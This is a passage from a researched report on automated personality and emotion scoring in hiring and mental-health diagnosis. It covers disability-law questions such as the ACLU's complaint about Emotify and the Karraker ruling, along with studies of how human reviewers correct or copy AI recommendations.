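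For comparison, the researchers analysed the experiment with fictitious résumés, which had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The fictitious applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if each decision were independent. But their résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for one to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and a good test would repeatedly reject weak ones, so the excess of repeated rejections is not a count of errors.

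The harm done by repeated rejection depends on how often the scores are wrong, which the study couldn't measure. If every employer relies on the same stored gameplay, a mistake can count against an applicant for most of a year, whereas a second manager holding a separate interview may notice what the first missed.

### Deaf and autistic applicants

Impact ratios are much harder to calculate for disabilities. Suppose 2% of applicants are autistic. An average position in the pymetrics data would then have about 48 autistic applicants. If only 40% of them disclosed it, the same share that disclosed their race, the analysis would include 19, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Law360 that vendors "tend to completely ignore the impacts on disability with their products".

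Several legal complaints describe how a hiring tool might disadvantage disabled people, but these are allegations, not measured error rates. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed one on behalf of a deaf, Indigenous employee of the software company Intuit who had interviewed for a promotion on HireVue's platform. According to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025), she alleged that she received AI-generated feedback advising her to "practice active listening" and was turned down. Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* reports that she also alleged that speech recognition often misinterprets non-white speakers with accents.

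Intuit and HireVue deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment from HireVue. If that is right, the case provides no evidence about automated scores, though a deaf applicant may still find a recorded interview harder than other applicants do.

In an earlier complaint, the ACLU (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, to act against Aon, the vendor of a personality questionnaire called ADEPT-15. The ACLU had also filed discrimination charges for an autistic applicant who encountered the test. The statements he recalled include "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" (The Daily Dot, *Aon is one of a growing number of companies using AI*). An autistic applicant who answers honestly may lose points for a symptom. According to Legal Dive, the ACLU argues in its complaint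 that the test's traits inherently overlap with characteristics closely related to the diagnostic criteria for autism and mental health disabilities.

### When a personality test is a medical examination

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer may not require a medical examination before making a job offer. The EEOC defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. Tests designed to identify a mental disorder count as medical, while tests of traits such as honesty, preferences and habits do not.

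The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied this distinction in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Three brothers worked for Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain. To become managers, they had to take a set of nine tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use in diagnosing mental disorders. One item was "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from". Anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the nine tests was not considered for promotion, which ruled out all three brothers.

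Rent-A-Center argued that it had used the MMPI only to measure personality. It had scored the answers by a vocational method instead of the clinical one, and no psychologist had interpreted them. A lower court accepted this argument. According to *Personality Tests in Jeopardy*, a law review article, courts had until then generally looked at whether a health professional gave and interpreted the test.

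The appeals court disagreed. It accepted that a high score on the paranoia scale doesn't mean someone has paranoid personality disorder, but reasoned that a person who does have the disorder would probably get a high score and could lose a promotion because of it. It concluded that the MMPI was "best categorized as a medical examination", because its designers intended it at least partly to reveal mental illness and because its use harms the job prospects of people with a mental disability.

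The ruling is limited because both sides had agreed to treat the promotion tests as tests given before a job offer. *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006) points out that Rent-A-Center never argued that the test was job-related and necessary for its business, so the court didn't consider that defence. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a disagreement with the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, over tests based on the MMPI.

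### The complaint about Emotify

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of emotional intelligence. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions, may screen out qualified people with these conditions, and could violate the ADA and California law.

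Criteria Corp's *Emotify* (2020), a brief for employers, describes a 20-minute test with three parts. In the first, the applicant sees 30 faces and has three seconds for each to decide whether a word matches the emotion shown. In the second, she predicts how everyday situations will make people feel, and in the third she chooses the best way to handle an emotion. An autistic applicant might do badly on the faces and still be an excellent accountant. Or she might be able to read the faces correctly but need more than three seconds for each.

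The ACLU's announcement includes no response from Criteria Corp. On its product page, the company recommends Emotify for jobs that require strong interpersonal skills, such as sales, customer service and management, and describes the results as objective. An employer could reasonably argue that reading a customer's mood is part of such work, but would need evidence that the test predicts job performance.

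The evidence in Criteria's brief is thin. Among 931 people, Emotify scores correlated at −0.19 with agreement that they experienced a lot of conflict at work, and at −0.12 with finding stressful events hard to get through. Both outcomes are self-reported, and the correlations are weak by the usual standards, although Criteria calls such correlations strong. Criteria refers employers to case studies for further evidence. Scores from two sittings about two weeks apart correlated at 0.77, just below the 0.80 that COTAN requires for important decisions.

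Criteria also reports a correlation of −0.13 between the third part of Emotify and the stress scale of a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. The correlation is far too weak to reveal anyone's state of mind, but Criteria presents this link with a mental health measure as a reason to use the test in hiring.

*Karraker* only partly supports the complaint. Rent-A-Center used questions from a clinical instrument, whereas Criteria developed Emotify for employers, based on an academic theory of emotional intelligence. A test can resemble a diagnostic test without being designed to reveal a disorder. However, the EEOC lists seven factors, such as a test's purpose and setting, and says a single one may be enough to make a test medical. Comparing autistic and non-autistic people who do the same job equally well would help settle whether Emotify excludes qualified applicants. The brief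 describes the sex, age and ethnicity of Emotify's comparison group but gives no results for disabled people.

### Whether a neuroticism score reveals illness

In a video-diary study by Ringwald and colleagues, language models rated negative affectivity, the clinical trait closest to neuroticism, and their ratings agreed moderately with clinical interviews. A program that infers neuroticism from speech may therefore reveal some information about illness, whether or not the employer wants it.

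That doesn't make the score a diagnosis. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a mental disorder and average 60 on a neuroticism scale, while the other 900 average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Suppose the employer rejects everyone who scores above 60.

| | With the disorder | Without the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50 | 143 |
| Accepted | 50 | 757 |

Only 26% of the rejected applicants have the disorder, so a high score is a poor reason to think that someone is ill. Yet the employer rejects half of the applicants with the disorder and only 16% of the others. These figures illustrate the appeals court's point about the paranoia scale, that a score can be nearly useless for diagnosing one person and still exclude many people with a disorder.

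Whether the law would treat such a score as a medical examination probably depends on what the developer designed it to measure. A model trained on a Big Five questionnaire resembles the trait tests that the EEOC permits, while a model trained to detect depression resembles one of the agency's hypothetical examples of a medical test, which identifies excessive anxiety, depression and certain compulsive disorders. A general language model can score the same transcript for either purpose, and the two prompts may differ by only a few words. The applicant can't tell which prompt was used, whereas the Karraker brothers could at least read the questions on their test.

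A very inaccurate score may reveal little about illness because it reveals little about the trait. For example, Hickman and colleagues trained models on self-reports, but the models' emotional stability scores were almost unrelated to new people's self-reports. An employer has no reason to use scores this inaccurate. Even questionnaire scores for emotional stability barely predict job performance, so for most jobs an employer would lose almost nothing by leaving this trait out of the assessment.

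### Group differences in diagnosis

One group may be diagnosed more often simply because more of its members are ill, so a clinic can't use the four-fifths test to check a diagnostic tool. It has to compare the tool's errors across groups. In Sun and colleagues' study of Chinese hospital records, GPT-4 was clearly less accurate for adolescents than for people over 60. Adolescents may have different disorders or less settled diagnoses, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model is biased against them. But a clinic for teenagers shouldn't rely on the model's overall accuracy figure.

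A test with the same error rates in every group can still affect groups unequally. Suppose a clinic treats everyone who tests positive for a disorder, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. In a group where 10% of people have the disorder, half of those treated won't have it, compared with 84% in a group where 2% of people have it.

The reference diagnosis can be biased too. If clinicians tend to overdiagnose a disorder in one group, a model that copies them will appear accurate for that group. A tool tested on interviews in English may also do worse in Polish or Persian. A clinic that wants to check a tool's accuracy on its own patients will often have too few of them. If the tool detects the disorder in 18 of 20 patients who have it from a small minority, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

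## What happens when a person reviews the tool's output

Employers and clinics often rely on human review to catch a tool's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But a reviewer affects the outcome only by changing the tool's results, and each change may correct an error or create one. Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas long before AI, and most of their findings don't favour human judgement.

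### Expert judgement against fixed rules

In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared skilled people's predictions with those of simple formulas. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he reviewed twenty studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations and found that the formulas consistently did better. Many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility.

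*Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* describes a later review by Grove and colleagues, which pooled 136 psychological and medical studies. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that statistical methods had a small average advantage of 0.12 standard deviations in that review, so experts and formulas must have done about equally well in many of the studies. The same article mentions a second review, in which statistical models were reliably but only slightly more accurate than mental health practitioners.

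The gap seems to be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In each, experts combined test scores, interviews and other information into an overall judgement, and a fixed rule combined the same information or less. The table shows how strongly each method's results correlated with later outcomes.

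| Outcome | Fixed rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades at university | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information about the applicants that the rule did not use.

The figure of 0.44 may be too high. The article lists nine results for job performance, and weighting them by sample size gives average correlations of 0.38 for the rules and 0.28 for the experts. Some of the rules were also tested on the same people used to set their weights. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and their strictest correction eliminated the rules' advantage for two of the outcomes they examined. But the rule predicted job performance better than the experts did in all nine comparisons. If half the applicants are suitable and the employer hires 30% of them, about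 68 of every 100 people hired would be suitable using the rules' correlation of 0.38, compared with about 63 using the experts' 0.28.

The experts' main weakness is inconsistency. An expert may give a lot of weight to one applicant's references and hardly any to another's, and these departures from her usual practice are mostly errors. Suppose a formula using her usual weights would correlate 0.38 with performance, but her actual ratings correlate only 0.75 with the formula's results. If her departures contain no useful information, her ratings will correlate 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.29 with performance. This explains why, as Kuncel and colleagues describe, a formula that imitates an expert's average weights usually predicts better than the expert does.

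Experts are still useful. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies of assessors who combined several methods by judgement, and found that their recommendations were useful predictors of job performance. Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at collecting information and poor mainly at combining it. The evidence counts against experts in the fifth of the six tasks, combining the scores, much more than in the third, gathering the material.

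Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) conclude that combining information by a fixed rule matches or outperforms human judgement in hiring and education, yet practitioners seldom use this method. The survey by Navandi and colleagues suggests that clinicians who assess depression seldom use it either.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled compared experts with rules. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied what happens when managers see a test result and may ignore it. They looked at 15 companies that hired people for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies introduced an online test with questions on personality, thinking skills, computer skills and situations at work. It rated 48% of applicants green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red.

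The test was useful even with managers in charge of hiring. The researchers mainly measured how long workers stayed, because half left within about three months. Workers hired after a workplace introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers made exceptions by hiring an applicant over someone with a better rating. Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for two jobs, and hires one green and one yellow. She has passed over four greens for the yellow applicant, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have produced the maximum of 2 × 8 = 16 exceptions, so her exception rate is 4 / 16 = 25%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

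Hoffman and colleagues found that workers left sooner when the manager who hired them overruled the test more often, even in comparisons between managers at the same workplace. This suggests that managers did not reserve exceptions for cases where they knew something important. They might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, but at the companies that recorded output per hour, the study found no sign that exceptions raised it.

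This is strong evidence that managers often overrule a test by mistake, but the data record only who was hired, not who received an offer. If four green applicants turn the job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, she appears to have ignored the test. The researchers adjusted for local conditions that would make refusals more common, but they couldn't fully remove the problem. The result is also an average, so some of the managers' exceptions were probably excellent decisions.

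### What a reviewer can add

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. No formula can include every such fact, because most are too rare to appear in the data. A reviewer might learn that the applicant for the shop job can't work on Saturdays, the shop's busiest day. A psychiatrist might discover that a patient's mood swings began the week he started taking steroids.

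A fact can seem decisive when it isn't, and a manager may feel as sure about a weak handshake as about a broken leg. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had an exception rate of 22%, so they can hardly have been acting only on rare facts.

Reviewers can also find errors in the input if they examine the material themselves. Someone who listens to the recording can notice that the speech recognition program misheard half of an answer. A clinician in the room can add what a transcript leaves out, such as restlessness or a blunted expression. A recruiter who sees only a name and a score can't spot a faulty transcript.

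Kuncel and colleagues reject another common argument, that a person will adapt to changing circumstances while a formula won't. They found no evidence in the literature of a job changing so much that a formula stopped working, and they point out that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a weight ought to change from positive to negative. If that happened, they think an expert should change the weights and keep applying the formula to everybody.

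Their reply works well for test scores that keep their meaning, but an AI tool's input can become less informative. When applicants began to use chatbots to write their answers, fluent text became weaker evidence about the person. An experienced recruiter may notice this before the vendor does, but changing or suspending the tool would probably still be better than letting each recruiter guess which answers are genuine.

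The person affected may deserve an explanation from somebody who can answer questions and reconsider the decision, which is a good reason to involve a human reviewer even if accuracy doesn't improve. However, a reviewer who can explain a decision isn't necessarily right. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. By that standard, an employer has to show that its reviewers improve on the tool.

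### When a second judgement makes a score more accurate

Whether a reviewer's opinion helps depends on how well it predicts the outcome and how much it overlaps with the tool's score. Suppose an employer converts the tool's scores and a reviewer's ratings to a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them. The tool's scores correlate with job performance at *r*₁, the reviewer's ratings at *r*₂, and the two with each other at *c*. The sum then has a variance of 2 + 2*c*, and its correlation with performance is

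(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*c*).

Giving a reviewer's ratings the same weight as a tool's scores can lower or raise validity. If the tool has a validity of 0.30 and the reviewer's ratings are unrelated to its scores, a reviewer with a validity of 0.10 brings the combined validity to (0.30 + 0.10) / √2 = 0.28, worse than the tool alone. A reviewer with a validity of 0.15 brings it to 0.32.

The reviewer improves the result only if her validity is above *r*₁ × (√(2 + 2*c*) − 1). The table shows this minimum for a tool with a validity of 0.30.

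| Correlation between tool and reviewer | Validity the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 |

A reviewer who mostly sees what the tool sees has to be nearly as good as the tool to add anything. For example, the corrected validity is about 0.31 for HireVue's competency scores and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Adding the area manager's interview rating to the software's score would raise the validity to 0.35 if the two were uncorrelated. If they correlated at 0.3, perhaps because both favour fluent speakers, the validity would stay at 0.31 and her forty minutes would add nothing. At the same correlation, adding a rating from a structured interview, which has a validity of 0.42, would raise the combined validity to 0.45.

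Weighting the reviewer and the tool equally is part of the problem. If the reviewer with a validity of 0.10 gets a third of the tool's weight, and her ratings are uncorrelated with the tool's scores, the combined validity rises to 0.32. A weak opinion can therefore help slightly if the employer gives it little weight. But if her ratings correlated with the tool's scores at 0.5, giving them any weight would make the prediction worse.

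In most organisations nobody sets such a weight. The reviewer sees the score and chooses how much it influences her decision. Two large experiments have measured what people do in that position. Neither tested personality scores, so they are evidence about how people treat a tool's advice in general.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, over 500 people acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which an imaginary project tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict both results from age, education, income and an "interview score"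 from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more. A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had.

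| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Repayment by the applicants chosen | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repayment if bankers had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The professionals did no better than random choice, with or without AI, although they would have earned more by following the AI's advice. The difference shown in the table is probably too large, because the models were trained on data from the same applicants that the professionals were judging.

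The AI's advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals continued to prefer Germans. The generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans. The shift towards men was clearest among male professionals, who favoured women when they decided alone and men when they had the generic AI. Human review therefore did not remove the generic AI's bias.

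Gaudeul and colleagues tested only one remedy, the fair AI, which reduced one bias but also made decisions somewhat less accurate. The 13 professionals interviewed after the experiment generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a tool. The researchers recommend such guidance, along with feedback and monitoring of outcomes, but the experiment didn't test whether any of these would work.

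The study showed that asking reviewers how they use a tool is a poor way to check how they actually use it. Participants who reported relying on the AI were no more likely than others to follow its recommendations. Participants given the fair AI rated it no fairer than other participants rated the generic AI.

### Screeners who followed biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 US residents to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each task had five candidates, all men. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The other four had equally good work histories, which the researchers had checked with a separate group of raters. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to pick two from one group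 and one from the other.

Participants did this first without AI and then three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI system, although the researchers had decided which candidates to recommend. The table shows the results for well-paid occupations.

| Recommendations | Tasks in which they favoured white candidates | Tasks in which participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
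| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The researchers used tests of real language models to set the moderate level of bias towards white candidates. At that level, participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. When the bias was severe, participants resisted it a little.

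Participants who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by some of its biases. A severe bias towards the group that stereotypes associate with the job changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points, but a severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. They may have recognised the first bias but missed the second because it was unfamiliar.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an implicit association test first would reduce bias. Half of the participants took the test before the screening task and half afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in speed indicate which ideas they connect, such as race and social status. Employers sometimes use it in training on unconscious bias. The University of Washington announced that bias dropped 13% among participants who took it first.

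Taking the test first changed how participants' choices differed between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs was about 13 points higher among participants who took the test first. That figure is an average over all the tasks, including those without biased recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist a biased tool. Preference for Asian candidates in badly paid jobs was about 13 points lower, which is less stereotypical but doesn't help Asian applicants for those jobs.

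### Why one experiment found 55% and the other 90%

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their main result in ways that at first seem hard to reconcile. Their conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, reports that professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) omits that figure and reports that people were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, which sounds like blind obedience. Yet the full conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software.

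All three descriptions fit the data. The professionals were equally likely to follow both kinds of AI because they hardly followed either. They agreed with even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, while someone choosing between two applicants without looking at the advice would agree with it half the time. Following the AI in one case out of ten and ignoring it in the other nine would produce the same 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55).

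The 90% from Washington is the share of tasks in which participants favoured the same racial group as a severely biased AI, not the share of individual recommendations they accepted. But chance would give 50% on either measure, so the two experiments did find very different behaviour.

The design of the tasks probably explains much of this. In Washington the four qualified candidates were equally good, time was short, and participants received the same payment whomever they chose, so they lost nothing by accepting the AI's suggestion. The European professionals earned more for better choices and saw applicants who differed in age, education and income, so they had their own reasons for preferring one. They also worked in hiring or lending, and those interviewed afterwards thought they could judge individual cases better than AI. A tired recruiter with 300 similar applications may behave more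 like the Washington participants, and a psychiatrist who knows her patient well more like the Europeans.

### Automation bias and loss of skill among clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows that the output is wrong. Professional experience reduces but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions presented as coming from AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both got about 80% of the images right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the inexperienced and 46% among the very experienced, even though the images contained all the information they needed.

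Errors in a language model's advice can also impair physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice did not contain these errors.

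Regular use of a tool may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Over a later three-month period, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

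Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from asking a distrustful patient about his childhood, and there seems to be no comparable study of personality assessment. The concern is still plausible, because if software conducts most first interviews, trainee psychiatrists will have fewer chances to learn how to conduct them, and they will later have to notice what the software failed to ask.

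### Copying the tool and overruling it badly

Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong result or rejecting a right one. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with only two possible answers, such as "invite" or "don't invite".

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules ten cases at random | 2 | 8 | 74 |
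| Overrules ten cases, six of them rightly | 6 | 4 | 82 |

The reviewer in the last row improves the result by only two cases, although she is much better than chance at finding errors. A reviewer has to be right in at least half of the cases she overrules to avoid increasing the total number of errors, and this becomes harder as the tool gets better. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, as a missed suicide risk does, overruling can be worthwhile even when the reviewer is right much less often.

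This helps to explain the results of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. It also did worse in decision tasks than in tasks such as writing. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved weaker AI than people use now. A person would presumably find it harder to improve on a stronger AI's output.

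Most automated personality scores are still weak, however, so a good interviewer may well be more accurate than the tool. In that case, the average result of those experiments would favour review, provided that the reviewer is good at the task, which a hurried manager using an unstructured interview may not be.

How often reviewers agree with a tool doesn't show which mistake they are making. The last two reviewers in the table both agree with it in 90% of cases, but one of them does harm. An employer can tell them apart only by finding out whether the reviewer or the tool was right, which is difficult because rejected applicants never do the job. A clinic would need a careful independent assessment of the patients on whom the clinician and the tool disagreed, and of some on whom they agreed.

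People who make these two mistakes also need opposite advice. A warning that the tool is often wrong might have helped the participants in Washington, who copied a biased tool. But it would have given the European recruiters and bankers another reason to ignore advice that was better than their own judgement.

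## Dividing the work between the tool and the expert

An employer or clinic can decide whether software or a person should do each of the six expert-input tasks. It then has to organise the review so that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The six tasks in turn

In both fields, people should keep the first task, choosing what to measure, because every later step depends on it. A language model can suggest traits from a job advertisement, but someone has to watch the shop's managers at work to learn whether the job is mainly managing stock and accounts. In diagnosis, some AI interviewers already make part of this choice. For example, GPT-4 picked the disorder to ask about in the interviews by Sikström and colleagues.

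Software can do much of the second task, building the instrument, though a psychologist still has to check the result on real people's answers.

In hiring, there is good evidence for automating the third task, gathering the material. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in *Voice AI in Firms* that the AI interviews in the experiment described earlier raised the chance of an offer by 12%, and that the people hired were no less productive. These interviews were more consistent and seem to have brought out more relevant information. But recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and technical glitches disrupted about 7% of these interviews.

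Automation can also drive applicants away. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different procedures. Compared with no interview, recording answers without an interviewer reduced the share who continued by 53%, and a live online interview reduced it by 20%. Recorded interviews especially deterred the best qualified applicants, and deterred women more than men. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (a version of *Better Together*), Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) found that three quarters of applicants invited to a 30 to 40 minute AI interview never completed it.

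The evidence for automated interviews in mental health care is much thinner. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 131 clinicians in England's talking therapy services about information that an AI tool had collected from patients. The survey was observational and the vendor's staff took part in the research, so it can't show that assessments improved. According to *Blocking the Reflection* (2026), no medical device for mental health contained a language model in January 2026. A chatbot could take patients' histories before their first appointments, but the clinic couldn't observe patients as they told them, and someone would have to be available if a patient mentioned suicide.

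For the fourth task, scoring, Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool rate the same 1,019 interviews. The AI's scores generally predicted applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' ratings, which varied with the time of day and depended heavily on the first answer. These results strongly support automated scoring of interviews, although employment a year later depends on much besides job performance.

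In the study by Aka and colleagues, an expert agreed with 96% of an AI's skill classifications in 60 interviews. The expert judged only whether candidates had shown any ability in a skill such as programming in JavaScript, which is far easier to check than agreeableness. Two members of the research team work for the platform that sells the interviews.

In diagnosis, software can add up questionnaires and rate what the patient said, while the clinician rates what only an observer can see.

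In hiring, a fixed rule can do most of the fifth task, combining the scores, without AI. The clinician has to do more of it in diagnosis, where other explanations must be ruled out.

The sixth task, explaining the decision and answering for it, should stay with people in both fields. A language model can draft a letter to a rejected applicant, but the reasons in the letter may not be the ones that produced the score, and the model can't take responsibility for a mistake.

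### Warning reviewers about errors

The easiest way to improve review is to give reviewers better instructions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Check the box!* (2023) with 93 people, nine in ten of them students. For each of two management jobs, participants had to pick the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard showed an assessment of each applicant, and participants could click through to the details. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title.

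One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the assessments. A third read that participants were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct picks out of five, first job | Correct picks out of five, second job |
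|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more, but none of the differences in correct picks was significant. The warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly than the first group did. Telling people they were responsible didn't change how much they checked or how well they chose. Half of the participants saw one overall score for each applicant and half saw three separate ratings, but this made no difference to their picks either.

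Kupfer and colleagues still recommend warnings and more detailed data to improve decisions. They point out that participants who checked more chose better, but careful people may both check more and choose better. The task was also easy, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, planting errors in a working system and telling reviewers which ones they missed. An employer could do this with fictitious applications so that no real applicant is harmed.

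Later experiments offer somewhat more support for warnings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in the third experiment, even with the warning, people with AI help made more errors than people without it.

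Experience may also help experts catch a tool's mistakes. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians read children's records, half the time with software that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were still right 67% of the time, while trainees never were. But the published percentages imply that this comparison rests on six decisions by trained clinicians and four by trainees. Overall, the software did not make the clinicians more accurate.

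### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

An employer can also have the area manager submit her rating of an applicant before she sees the software's score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They had 150 laypeople judge three criminal cases with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

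| | Judged before seeing the advice | Judged after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

Judging before seeing the tool's advice protected people from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. The protection faded quickly. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% answered correctly, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not significant. An employer therefore has to keep the first rating and use it, for example by asking a second person to review the case whenever that rating differs sharply from the tool's score.

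The order mattered less in a trial where 70 American physicians worked on written general medicine cases with a customised version of GPT-4 (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, though seeing the analysis first led to better final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so these physicians had good reason to follow it. Most automated personality scores are far less accurate, so it is safer for experts to make their own judgement before seeing them.

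Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI received the physician's answer along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis tended to follow that answer. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should give the AI only the case.

### Fixed rules and written exceptions

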